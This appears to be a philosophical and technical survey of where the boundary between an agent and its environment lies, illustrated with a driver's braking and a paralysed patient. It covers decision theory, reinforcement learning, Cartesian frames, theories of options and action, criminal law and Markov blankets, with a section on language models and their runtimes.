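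The driver also feels the pedal and corrects the pressure, so the chain is a loop. Regrouping still works if the analyst applies it at every moment, and if a link with a memory, such as a tiring muscle, keeps that memory when it moves across the boundary.

It stops working when something changes a link from outside the chain. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations behind a person's thinking as well as what they perceive. A sleepless night does the same to the driver. It replaces b with a different function, and no list of observations at the brain's edge would include that change. A modeller can add tiredness as an input, but the boundary then has a crossing point that the original interface left out.

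### How the best option changes

Suppose that the driver sees the cyclist and can either command the brake or coast. A command to brake produces a hard press with probability 0.9, which is worth 10, and otherwise a weak press, which is worth 0. Coasting is worth 2. (A weak press might be worse than coasting because the driver, believing that the van is stopping, doesn't steer clear.)

With the boundary at the brain, the options are commanding braking and commanding coasting. Commanding braking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and commanding coasting has 2. The driver who commands braking has therefore done as well as possible.

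If the leg counts as part of the agent, the options are pressing hard, pressing weakly and coasting, with utilities of 10, 0 and 2. The driver behaves as before, but that behaviour now counts as a policy of pressing hard 90% of the time and weakly 10% of the time. Its expected utility is still 9, which is 1 less than that of the best option, always pressing hard.

If the muscles are the only unreliable link, the four boundaries compare as follows.

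| Boundary | Best expected utility | Driver's expected utility | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nerves | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Muscles | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Skin | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The best value jumps only when the boundary moves across the unreliable link. Nerves that transmit every command correctly can be on either side of the boundary without affecting the best value.

The shortfall of 1 is the most that anyone could gain by making the leg more reliable, through exercise, better shoes or a more sensitive pedal. It would be unfair to criticize the driver's reasoning for this shortfall, since no command available to the brain is worth 10.

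A less reliable leg changes the advice as well as the score. If cramp cuts the chance of a hard press to 0.1, commanding the brake is worth only 1, so a driver whose boundary is at the brain should coast. If the boundary is at the leg, the best option is still to press hard. An instructor who shouts "press hard!" is recommending that option, but the driver cannot choose it directly.

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* separates the command that an agent issues from the action that follows. A shopping program may issue a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 each but fail to buy them because the shop has run out or the price has changed. Philosophers disagree about whether a person chooses the command or the action.

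### Sutton and Barto's convention

Most work on reinforcement learning follows a convention from the field's best-known textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors usually belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They apply the earlier rule that an agent ends where its control ends, and require that control to be absolute.

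They treat rewards the same way. An animal presumably computes its rewards inside its body, but the rewards define the task, so the agent must not be able to set them at will. The part of a person's brain that computes rewards therefore counts as part of the environment.

By this criterion, the driver's leg belongs outside the agent, and the right benchmark is 9. But the criterion requires "absolute control", and nerves can fail too, as can the brain tissue that forms a command. Applied strictly, it moves the boundary inwards until the agent contains little except the choice itself. Sutton and Barto avoid this by basing the boundary on the task, so that it is determined once someone has picked the states, actions and rewards. In their example of a vat of bacteria, the actions are target temperatures, and separate systems run the heaters. A robot arm that has to learn fast, smooth movements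 needs actions closer to the hardware, such as the voltages applied to its motors. One robot can contain several agents, with the decisions of a higher-level agent forming part of what a lower-level one observes.

They also set the driving problem as an exercise. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and students have to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one. The chapter gives no answer, but its criterion rules out some answers for some drivers, since a driver on ice doesn't control the forces on the tyres.

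Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control and understanding. A learner driver finds out how hard their foot has pressed by feeling the van lurch, while an experienced driver just presses. In the braking example, the gap between the two benchmarks is 10 − 10r when r, the chance that the leg responds, is at least 0.2. The gap disappears when r reaches 1, and the calculation then no longer depends on which side of the boundary the leg is on.

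### What stays fixed and what moves

Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* puts the pattern in the braking example in general terms. The expected return of a fixed policy from a given starting point doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. That corresponds to the driver's 9 in every row. Several other quantities do depend on it:

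- value functions, which give the expected future reward from each situation;
- the optimal policy and its value;
- Bellman errors, which measure how badly an estimate of one situation's value fits the reward that follows plus the estimate for the next situation.

Moving the boundary can change what an analysis guarantees about a program without changing what the program earns. Suppose a program meets situation A or situation B with equal probability. It has only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and its only available estimate of the reward is 0.5 for both. If the boundary makes A and B different states, the estimate is wrong in both, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the boundary makes them a single state, the reward there is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the estimate of 0.5 is exactly right. In this simple case, a standard theorem guarantees at least the best possible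 value minus twice the square root of the average squared error. That is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 with two states and 0.5 with one. The program earns 0.5 on average either way and can never earn less than 0, so the guarantee of −0.5 is true but useless.

Jiang also considers an extreme boundary, where the outcome of every random event is fixed in advance and stored in the environment, like the numbers in a computer's random number generator. The condition of the driver's leg would then already determine how it will respond. Someone who could read that condition would brake when the leg was going to respond and coast when it wasn't, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Always commanding the brake falls 0.2 short of this. The same behaviour can therefore be optimal, 0.2 short of optimal or 1 short, depending on where the boundary is drawn.

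Records of past braking may not show whether the leg is random or has a hidden condition that fixes each response. Jiang proves a result of this kind for a single estimate and two possible sources of data. In one, outcomes are coin flips. In the other, each outcome depends entirely on a detailed state, and there are so many states that none is likely to occur twice in the records. No method can tell these apart much better than by guessing. Somebody who could restore exactly the same state several times could do it, because the outcomes would then vary only if they were random. Programmers can do this with a simulator, but nobody can do it with a leg. (This is Proposition 10 in the 2019 paper. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites that number for the list of quantities above, which is in a separate discussion.)

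The choice also matters in practice when one system learns by copying another. Jiang constructs a case in which the expert sees something at the last step that the learner cannot see, and so always gets the full reward. The expert's earlier actions don't affect its reward, so they can be anything, but the learner needs to get those actions right. Similarly, a driver who could see round corners would have no reason to slow down before them, so copying that driver would be dangerous for anyone who couldn't.

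### Cartesian frames

Jiang compares boundaries that an analyst has already drawn. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define operations for getting from one to another. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible outcomes is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's states, and · is a function that assigns an outcome in W to each pair of an option and a state. It amounts to a decision table without probabilities. With the boundary at the brain, the braking problem is this frame:

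| | Leg obeys | Leg slips |
|---|---|---|
| Command the brake | 10 | 0 |
| Coast | 2 | 2 |

*Internalising* moves something from the environment into the agent. We sort the environment's states into groups and let the agent choose the group as well as its original option. The environment then chooses only the state within that group. Here each state can be its own group, which leaves the environment nothing to choose. The agent has four options: brake and obey (10), brake and slip (0), coast and obey (2), and coast and slip (2). The last two always give the same outcome, so the framework allows us to merge them. This leaves a hard press, a weak press and coasting, the same options as in the decision problem with the boundary at the leg.

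The shortfall of 1 arises because an agent in a Cartesian frame can freely choose any of its options. Counting the leg as part of the agent therefore turns slipping from a misfortune into something the agent could have chosen not to do. The outcomes are the same, but the description wrongly implies that the driver can choose not to slip.

*Externalising* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We sort the agent's options into groups, then separate the choice of a group from the choice of a member. If we group the four options above by command, and the agent chooses the group while the environment chooses the member, we get the original table back after deleting duplicate columns. If we instead group them by what the leg does and let the environment choose the group, the agent needs a plan that names a member of each group. There are four such plans, including "brake if the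 leg will obey, coast if it will slip". That plan's outcomes are 10 and 2, so with the same probabilities its expected utility is 9.2, the value for a driver who can tell beforehand whether the leg will obey.

An analyst who treats the leg as part of the environment must therefore also say whether the agent learns, before choosing, what the leg will do.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the smaller agent a multiplicative subagent of the larger one and compare the two to a player and a team. The team's action combines what each player does, and for any one player, the others are part of the environment. In the same way, the brain is a subagent of the brain and leg together, and a sales department is a subagent of its company. The framework doesn't yet include probability, so the 0.9 and the expected utilities have to come from elsewhere. Frames alone show which options an agent has, but not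 which is best.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an agent depends partly on the observer's choices. They use four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

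For the boundary, they rely on Jiang and other work about where agents end. For the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. Causal tests can separate such cases, but the answer depends on which variables the tester puts in the model. Goals are harder still, because every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule it out. Adaptivity depends on which changes count. A driver who brakes for every cyclist and for nothing else responds to the road, yet always follows the same rule.

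Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is good evidence that people have to choose, but it doesn't show that any choice is as good as another.

The adaptivity case hardly requires a choice. The driver's behaviour varies with the road while the driver's rule stays the same, so observers can resolve the disagreement by saying which they mean. For goals, the zero reward fits a driver who brakes and a driver who speeds up equally well, so it predicts nothing, and an observer who wants predictions has a reason to reject it. Abel and colleagues could reply that wanting predictions is one more commitment, but scientists need the same commitment to prefer any hypothesis to any other, so it isn't specific to agency.

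Their evidence about causal variables is also narrower than their conclusion. They claim that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers. There may still be other cases in which every plausible set gives the same answer, and a person driving a van may well be one of them.

The braking example suggests that a purpose can settle where the boundary goes. Someone advising the driver needs options that the driver can take, and so needs the boundary at the brain. A physiotherapist wants to know what a better leg would be worth, and so needs both benchmarks. Either could make a worse recommendation by drawing the line in the wrong place. Abel and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and mention usefulness, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as a candidate. They say that they have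 no formal proof of their main claim, but their argument gives reason to doubt that any boundary is correct for every purpose, unless a statistical test such as a Markov blanket can find one.

In quantum mechanics, the position of the line between an observed system and its observer is arbitrary in a much stronger sense. In *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932), the mathematician John von Neumann divided the world into these two parts because the theory has one rule for how a system develops undisturbed and another for what happens when someone measures it. He then considered a person reading a thermometer. The observed system might be only the substance being measured, or it might also include the thermometer, the light that travels from it, or the person's eye and optic nerve. Von Neumann required the theory to give the same predictions wherever the line was drawn, and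 he showed that it could.

Suppose a quantum system is in a combination of states, where state k has coefficient cₖ. If the observer measures the system directly, result k has probability |cₖ|². Suppose we now move the line so that the instrument is part of the observed system. The original system and the instrument interact, which links each state of the system to its own pointer position, with the same coefficient. When the observer reads the pointer, position k again has probability |cₖ|². The two descriptions agree on the result of this measurement, but not on every experiment that someone might perform on the system and instrument together, which is one reason physicists still argue about the line.

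Decision models meet von Neumann's requirement when they predict what happens, because regrouping the links leaves every probability on the road unchanged. They don't meet it when they judge what would have been best, because that depends on alternatives that never occurred, and each boundary gives a different set of alternatives. An analyst who only wants to predict collisions can put the boundary anywhere, but one who wants to criticise the driver has to justify where they put it.

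### A language model and the software around it

An analyst can only redraw the boundary of a person, but engineers can also move the parts of some artificial agents. A large language model is a program trained mainly to predict text, and it cannot search the web or buy anything without other software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls that software the runtime, and calls the line between the model and the runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body. The term describes the system's design and doesn't imply anything about minds.

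A typical system works in a loop. The runtime assembles a text containing the user's goal, a description of the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with reasoning and a request, such as a search. The runtime reads the request, checks that it is allowed, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies. In many systems, the runtime also contains that rule, along with the rules for memory and error recovery.

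An analyst who draws the boundary around the model alone treats its actions as pieces of text, and the runtime corresponds to the driver's muscles. With the runtime included, the actions are the searches and purchases themselves. If the runtime misreads one in ten correct requests, the model could be doing as well as it can while the combined system falls short, as in the braking example. A developer needs the inner boundary to decide whether to retrain the model or repair the runtime, while a customer deciding whether to use the product mostly needs the outer one.

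The boundary also affects what a test of "the model" measures. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime words its instructions, describes the tools and writes out memories. A model may look less capable than it is, and a small repair to the runtime can produce a large and unexpected improvement. The paper considers this a safety problem because evaluators may have tested the model with the worse runtime.

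It also contrasts these systems with brains, where the parts that predict are densely connected to those that select and correct movements. In a language model system, the model and the runtime can communicate only through a narrow channel of text, which the paper argues is a limitation. It reports no experiments of its own, so how much this matters is still unknown. But the narrow channel gives this boundary an advantage over the ones in the driver's body, because developers can record and inspect everything that crosses it.

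Engineers can move a function such as the stopping rule from the runtime into the model by training the model on the results of long tasks until it learns when to stop. Redrawing the boundary only changes how we group the functions, but retraining replaces some of them, so the system may stop at different times and do different things. The paper arranges designs by where such control sits, from services that only advise while people keep the authority to act, to integrated agents that learn to manage their own memory, stopping and recovery. According to the paper, integrated agents should cope better with disturbances but be harder to constrain and audit, because fewer of the important decisions cross a boundary that outsiders can watch.

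It also predicts that companies will sell models and runtimes as single products. The boundary between the two would then be inside the product, where customers cannot see it. A customer whose assistant bought the wrong thing could not tell whether the model had generated a request for the wrong item or the runtime had misread a correct request.

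## What a person directly chooses: a decision, a trying or a movement

A patient wakes in hospital at night and wants a nurse. She decides to raise her right arm, not knowing that an injection has paralysed it, and the arm doesn't move. Was raising it one of her options? We can't answer this from expected utilities alone, because the delivery driver's highest expected utility was for a clear crossing, which no driver can choose. The answer also affects where we draw the boundary between the patient and the outside world. The boundary is her skin if her options are movements, but if they are decisions, her own arm is part of the outside world.

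Suppose the patient would bring the nurse if she raised her arm, which is worth 10, or if she called out, which is worth 6 because it would also wake the ward. She knows that her voice works and is 95% sure that her arm does. A failed attempt to raise her arm is worth 0, so deciding to raise it has an expected utility of 9.5.

### Why movements make awkward options

Now suppose she is only 50% sure her arm will work. Deciding to raise it has an expected utility of 5, so she should call out. But if "I raise my arm" is one of her options, its expected utility is 10, because her arm works in every case in which she raises it. The formula gives failure a probability of zero. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options therefore can't include things she thinks she might try and fail to do.

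*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes a stranger consequence. Suppose the patient doesn't need a nurse, is 99% sure that her arm works, and counts paralysis as a loss of 1,000. If her arm goes up, it isn't paralysed. "I raise my arm" therefore scores at least 10 higher than leaving the arm where it is, even though nobody can prevent paralysis by raising an arm. Causal decision theory doesn't avoid this result, because supposing that she raises her arm already means supposing that it works.

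### Hedden's case for decisions

Hedden sets three conditions on options.

- **Ability.** The agent can actually do it.
- **Belief.** The agent believes that she can do it.
- **Same mind, same options.** Anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

Hedden supports the last two with a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could wade across, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. He thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but couldn't get across. If each woman's options were whatever she could do, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to go home, and neither could tell which of them she was.

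These conditions rule out the simplest lists. A list of everything the patient can do might include things she doubts she can do. A list of everything she believes she can do would include raising her arm, which she can't do. A list of everything she knows she can do would omit raising her arm, but would include it for a woman with the same beliefs and a working arm. Hedden attributes the first list to Jeffrey and Lewis. Schwarz says in a blog post that this is a mistake, and the passages Hedden quotes support Schwarz. Lewis writes of what the agent can make true "at will", and Jeffrey of what she can be sure is true if she wishes it.

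Hedden concludes that options are decisions. The patient's options are to decide to raise her arm, to decide to call out, and so on. He borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. Whether the patient can decide to raise her arm then depends on her beliefs, not her nerves. She can make this decision, which is worth 9.5, and in making it she does what she ought to do.

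Two further examples support Hedden. Someone who would like to skip church believes that God punishes people who decide to stay at home but not people who oversleep. Staying at home can look attractive because it might happen through oversleeping, but deciding to stay at home can't happen that way. In the second example, a professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it. The professor expects not to write it after accepting. If the options are to accept or decline, the professor ought to decline, but if "accept and write" is a separate option, the professor ought to do that. Hedden avoids this conflict because, on his view, the professor's only options are the decisions available now, and the best of these is deciding to decline. Any theory that gives each person a single list of options at a time would share this advantage.

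### Koon's argument from doomed doubles

Something can block a decision just as paralysis blocks a movement. In cases named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a hidden being monitors someone's brain and will intervene if that person is about to make a particular decision. Under the ability condition, the blocked decision isn't an option for that person. But it is an option for someone in the same mental state who isn't being monitored, which violates the condition that people in the same mental state have the same options. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to people obstructed by such a being.

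Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, thinks this excuse is far too broad. A man with some savings could decide to invest them, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will intervene only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. The man does not want to die and buys the tickets. The angel does nothing, and it seems fair to criticise the man for wasting his money. Hedden later limited the excuse to cases where the intervening being blocks the option that looks best. To answer this version, Koon replaces the angel with an imp that would stop the man from investing. It would still be irrational for the man to jump into the woodchipper instead of buying tickets, so he is still subject to rational requirements.

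Koon's main argument doesn't need anyone to be watching the agent.

1. For any person at any moment, there could be a double in exactly the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps under an unseen bus.
2. Even deciding takes some time, so the double cannot carry out any option.
3. By the ability condition, the double has no options.
4. If the same mind has the same options, the original person has none either.
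5. So nobody ever has any options.

Since people have options, one of the conditions must be false. Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it people could be at fault for failing to cure cancer.

Hedden might restrict his condition to people who live long enough to decide. This would handle the bus case but not the angel case, since the saver survives and can still make two of his three decisions. Restricting it further, to people whom nothing obstructs, would make a person's options depend on facts outside the mind, which is what Koon set out to show. Options could still be decisions, though. The patient who is 50% sure she can raise her arm needs to include the chance of failure in her calculation, and she can do so if her option is "I decide to raise my arm", whether or not outside events such as a bus can affect what she is able to decide.

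Koon proposes that options are exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. An atomic movement is what the agent does over a short interval with one of the smallest units under her conscious control, usually a muscle or a mental faculty. An option assigns one such movement to every unit she controls. If people can't choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, those don't count as different movements. Even so, someone with only 20 units and five possible movements for each would have 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, before ruling out those that no one could perform together. Koon accepts this "dizzying proliferation" and points out that a detailed list of decisions would be just as long.

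The patient can't control her arm muscles, so no combination on her list includes raising her arm. Her best available movement is to call out, so the theory apparently implies that she ought to do that, even though everything she knows favours raising her arm. Koon grants that an "ought" tied to real abilities will sometimes give poor guidance, since nobody knows their own abilities infallibly. That seems a serious drawback here, because the advice depends on an injection the patient doesn't know about. Since mental faculties also count as units, Koon could perhaps list the effort to raise an arm as a separate movement. Koon's account would then give the same answer as Hedden's about what the patient should do.

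### Schwarz's invented propositions

Schwarz also starts with three conditions, which he illustrates with a choice between turning left and turning right.

- **Ability.** A proposition is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true. "I lift off into the sky" is not an option.
- **Cover.** For anything the agent can make true, there is some option whose choice would make it true. A list with only "I turn left" on it is incomplete.
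- **Maximality.** No option entails another. If "I raise my left hand" is on the list, "I raise a hand" shouldn't be.

An option must also leave out anything the agent is unsure about. Someone picks a berry that is a blueberry but might, for all they know, be a poisonous tutsan berry. "I eat a blueberry" would be a bad description of the option because it hides the risk of poisoning, just as "I raise my arm" hides the risk of paralysis.

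Schwarz argues that an agent's options can't be decisions either. In an example he takes from Jeffrey, a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls thousands of slightly different configurations of his joints, and by Cover each needs its own option. "He decides to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between them. "He decides to put his joints in configuration V" does, but he doesn't know which configuration that is. If someone offered him a prize for choosing V, he could fail to win it without being irrational, which wouldn't be possible if V were one of his options under that description.

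People can also be wrong about their own decisions. In standard models of deliberation, an agent is certain of the option she chooses. Schwarz doubts that deciding to turn left could by itself make someone certain that she had decided to do so. She might be unsure what she decided, or whether she really decided anything.

Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision module sends a command, L, that normally moves it to the left. Schwarz adds an item, L*, to the things to which the robot assigns probabilities. L* is a label and doesn't mean "I move left" or "I decide to move left". A reliable mechanism ensures that L occurs whenever the robot chooses L*. The robot might be 80% confident of moving left given L*, and learn from experience that this falls to 50% when the floor is slippery. Schwarz proposes the same for people. Each inner state that can control a person's behaviour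 gets its own label, and the person chooses between these labels, which Schwarz calls "virtual" option propositions.

The labels satisfy Cover because there is one for each of the marksman's configurations. They also contain no information about the outside world, so the marksman can be certain of his label without being certain of anything about his joints. In the hospital case, the patient chooses the label that usually leads to a raised arm. Its expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, the same as that of the decision in Hedden's account. When the arm doesn't move, she can lower her confidence that this label will raise it.

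Nobody can give advice in such labels. Schwarz replies that using ordinary descriptions instead, such as "eat a berry from that bush", rarely changes the result. When failure is a serious possibility, an adviser can say "decide to eat a berry".

A harder problem concerns agents who suspect that something will stop them from deciding. Suppose you think a demon may strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. That seems to be a reason not to decide to turn left. But if you do make the decision, the demon can't have stopped you, so the probability of being struck down given the decision is zero, and the calculation again leaves out the risk. Schwarz is inclined to limit decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. Excluding demons matters little, but a person who suspects that panic will stop her from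 deciding may pose the same problem.

The conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026) defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant selects from the few that come to mind, not from every restaurant in town. The account also separates two reasons a person might never consider becoming a doctor. They may lack the information to imagine it, or they may imagine it but assume it isn't possible for someone like them. This is a better description of how people deliberate than a list of 95 trillion movements. But it describes choices without evaluating them, and it counts raising the arm as an option for a patient who can't do it.

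For the patient who is 95% sure of her arm, the four accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Was raising her arm an option? | What she ought to do | Where the outside world begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedden | No, but deciding to raise it was | Decide to raise it | Just after the decision |
| Koon | No | Call out, unless mental effort counts as a movement | Beyond the muscles and faculties she controls |
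| Schwarz | No, but a label that usually leads to it was | Choose that label | Just after the inner control state |
| *Options as mentalia* | Yes, since she thought it feasible | No recommendation | Outside her mind |

### Where an action happens

The patient may have chosen well, but it is less clear whether she did anything. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. Hornsby (1980), in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising*, treats this as a search for a missing condition. My arm can rise without my raising it, so something else must be true when I do raise it. The patient seems to meet this further condition without moving. A knee that jerks when a doctor taps it is the opposite case, a movement that doesn't meet the condition.

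The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard answered that what is left over is an act of will, and that strictly speaking this is all anyone ever does. On his account, the patient acted just as fully as someone whose arm went up, and the knee jerk wasn't an action because nobody willed it. Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 that if willing makes an act voluntary, then either the willing is itself voluntary and needs an earlier willing, and so on, or it is not voluntary, in which case it is hard to see how it could make anything else voluntary. A defender of Prichard can stop this regress by saying that willing is voluntary in itself, but that leaves unexplained what makes something voluntary, which willing was supposed to explain.

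In her 1980 book *Actions*, Hornsby replaced willing with trying. She held that every action is a trying that takes place inside the body and causes the body to move. Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, finds three arguments in the book.

The first argument is about verbs. If Peter raises his arm, he causes it to rise. Hornsby infers that Peter's raising his arm is an event that causes the rising, and whatever causes an arm to rise is presumably inside the body. In another argument, a man learns that he can contract certain muscles in his forearm by clenching his fist. The muscles contract before the fist closes. If his action causes the contraction, it must happen even earlier, and therefore inside him.

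The third argument relies on failed tryings. William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in one arm but could still move it. Someone asked the man to close his eyes and put his hand on his head, then held his arm down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that the arm hadn't moved. He had tried to move it, but the trying apparently stayed inside his body. Hornsby argued that successful tryings are internal too, and that actions are therefore internal, because they are successful tryings.

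Steward accepts that actions are tryings but denies that they are inside the body. She distinguishes the causes of a movement from an agent's causing of it. Switches clicking and circuits closing inside a washing machine are causes of the clothes' spinning, but the whole machine spins them, and anyone can watch it do so. Similarly, nerve signals are among the causes of an arm's rising, but the person's raising of the arm happens where the person is. A causing can also continue after its effect has begun. A golfer's swing continues after the club has hit the ball, and clenching a fist can continue after the muscles have contracted.

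This is a convincing reply to the arguments about verbs and muscles, but it is less satisfying for failed tryings, where there is no movement for the agent to cause. Steward says that the trying still takes place where the person is, and that we needn't locate it more precisely. That may be true, but it makes the trying rather elusive. *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986) also keeps tryings out of the head, by identifying them with physical movements, but a paralysed arm doesn't move. The patient doesn't intentionally cause the knee jerk, so neither Steward nor Hornsby counts it as an action.

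Hornsby has since changed her mind. In *Actions and Activity* (Hornsby, 2012), she says that in her earlier arguments she wrongly assumed that if raising an arm involves causation, one event must cause another. She now treats raising an arm as an activity, like strolling, that someone is engaged in for as long as they are causing the arm to go up, so there is no earlier event to look for inside the body. An arm lifted by a gust of wind goes up without any such activity, and the same presumably applies to a reflex. On this account, the activity begins only when the arm begins to rise, so the paralysed patient never starts to raise her arm, and her trying must be something other than this activity.

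Donald Davidson wrote that we never do more than move our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature" (quoted in George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*). The driver moves a foot, and what the pedal, the brakes and the van then do is up to nature. Davidson was concerned with primitive actions, those that we don't do by doing something else. *Action and Aberration* discusses the related idea of a basic action, and explains that raising an arm is usually basic because we don't usually raise it by doing something else.

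Davidson doesn't count a knee jerk as an action, because the person doesn't do it intentionally under any description. The patient is a harder case, since whether her arm moves is also up to nature. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn considers moving Davidson's line inwards, so that all we really do is will things and what the body does is up to nature. He then doubts that this account can be complete, because people try to mend things and find love, often without thinking about their muscles. Davidson allowed "movement" to include mental acts such as deciding, so he could say that the patient acted by deciding, but he would then no longer be drawing the line at the body's movements.

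Others hold that what a person directly chooses can extend beyond bodily movement. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) argues that skiing is a single activity that extends beyond the body and needs a surface to push against, rather than a movement of the legs that causes the skis to move. This view fits skilled drivers well, since they attend to the road and not to their ankles, but it offers little help with the patient, whose attempt didn't move her hand.

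These accounts concern where an action takes place, while the theories of options concern what a person ought to choose, so the two don't compete directly. Someone could accept both Hedden's view that we choose decisions and Steward's view that our actions take place out in the open.

### The voluntary act in criminal law

Criminal courts need a working definition of an act. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined an act as a voluntary muscular contraction and nothing else. On his view, crooking a finger is the same act whether or not there is a trigger next to it. The loaded pistol and the person in front of it are circumstances that make the act wrong. Holmes therefore ends the act at the muscles, further out than Prichard does but well short of the skis.

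The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, uses the words differently. It defines an act as a bodily movement, whether voluntary or not, and then requires that a person's liability rest on conduct that includes a voluntary act. It lists movements that don't qualify:

- reflexes and convulsions;
- movements during unconsciousness or sleep;
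- conduct under hypnosis;
- any other movement that isn't a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

Because of the word "habitual", an experienced driver who presses the accelerator without thinking still does so voluntarily. So the delivery driver's conduct includes many voluntary acts, even if braking late was partly a failure to act. That alone doesn't make the driver guilty, since most crimes also require a state of mind such as recklessness.

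If a convulsion had pushed the driver's foot down, that movement would not be a voluntary act. But conduct only has to *include* a voluntary act, so a court can consider an earlier one. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a man whose car killed four children while he was having an epileptic seizure. He knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive anyway.

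The Code also allows liability for omissions, but only if the person was physically able to do what they failed to do. A lifeguard with paralysed arms would not be guilty of failing to throw a rope, even if they had believed they could. This requirement does not depend on the person's beliefs, and it is close to the ability condition on which Hedden, Koon and Schwarz all rely.

An intention with no act isn't a crime. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone reasoned that a court can know what is in someone's mind only through outward actions. Difficulty of proof can't be the only reason, because a diary might record an intention beyond any doubt. A law against intentions would also punish people who would have abandoned theirs, and enforcing it would require the state to investigate what people think. The Code does punish attempts, but it requires a "substantial step" towards the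 crime that strongly corroborates the person's purpose.

Suppose a man points a loaded pistol at someone, decides to fire and finds that his finger is paralysed. According to Prichard, the man has just performed the same kind of act as a successful killer. Under the Code, he performed no act at that moment, because no part of his body moved. A court could still convict him of attempted murder for loading and aiming the pistol.

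## Tests that claim to find an agent's boundary

Criminal law sets the boundary of an act by definition. Some scientists and philosophers hope instead to find the boundary of an agent with a test. They have looked for statistical independence between inside and outside, for behaviour that adapts to its consequences, for places where a system's parts interact only weakly, and for objects outside the head that serve as memory. The analyst must supply something before each test can start, usually a list of variables, and in the driver's case that choice greatly affects the answer.

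### Markov blankets

Suppose we sort the variables of a system into internal variables I, external variables E and a set B between them. B is a Markov blanket if

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

In words, once we know B, learning about the outside adds nothing to what we know about the inside, and vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988. In a causal diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Anyone who knows the values of the variables in the blanket can ignore the rest of the diagram when predicting that variable.

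The driver's braking passes along a chain:

brain → nerve → muscle → foot → van

If we write each link by its initial, the probability of any full set of values is P(b)P(n | b)P(m | n)P(f | m)P(v | f). Dividing by P(m) gives the probabilities for someone who already knows what the muscle did:

P(b, n, f, v | m) = [P(b)P(n | b)P(m | n) / P(m)] × [P(f | m)P(v | f)] = P(b, n | m) × P(f, v | m)

So the muscle is a blanket, with the brain and nerve on one side and the foot and van on the other. If we know the muscle contracted hard, the chance that the van slows is the same whether the brain sent a command or the leg cramped. The same calculation works for the nerve and for the foot. Because the formula holds at every middle link, we can't use it to decide whether the driver ends at the nerves, the muscles or the skin. Describing the chain in more detail adds more candidates for the boundary,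 since every synapse on the way to the leg is another link.

The calculation also leaves out the feedback that makes the real chain a loop. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, point out that the intuition behind blankets comes from diagrams without loops or time. In a loop, the present state of the muscle doesn't separate the brain from the van, because both are still affected by what the muscle did a second ago. To separate them, we would need a record of everything that has crossed the boundary in either direction.

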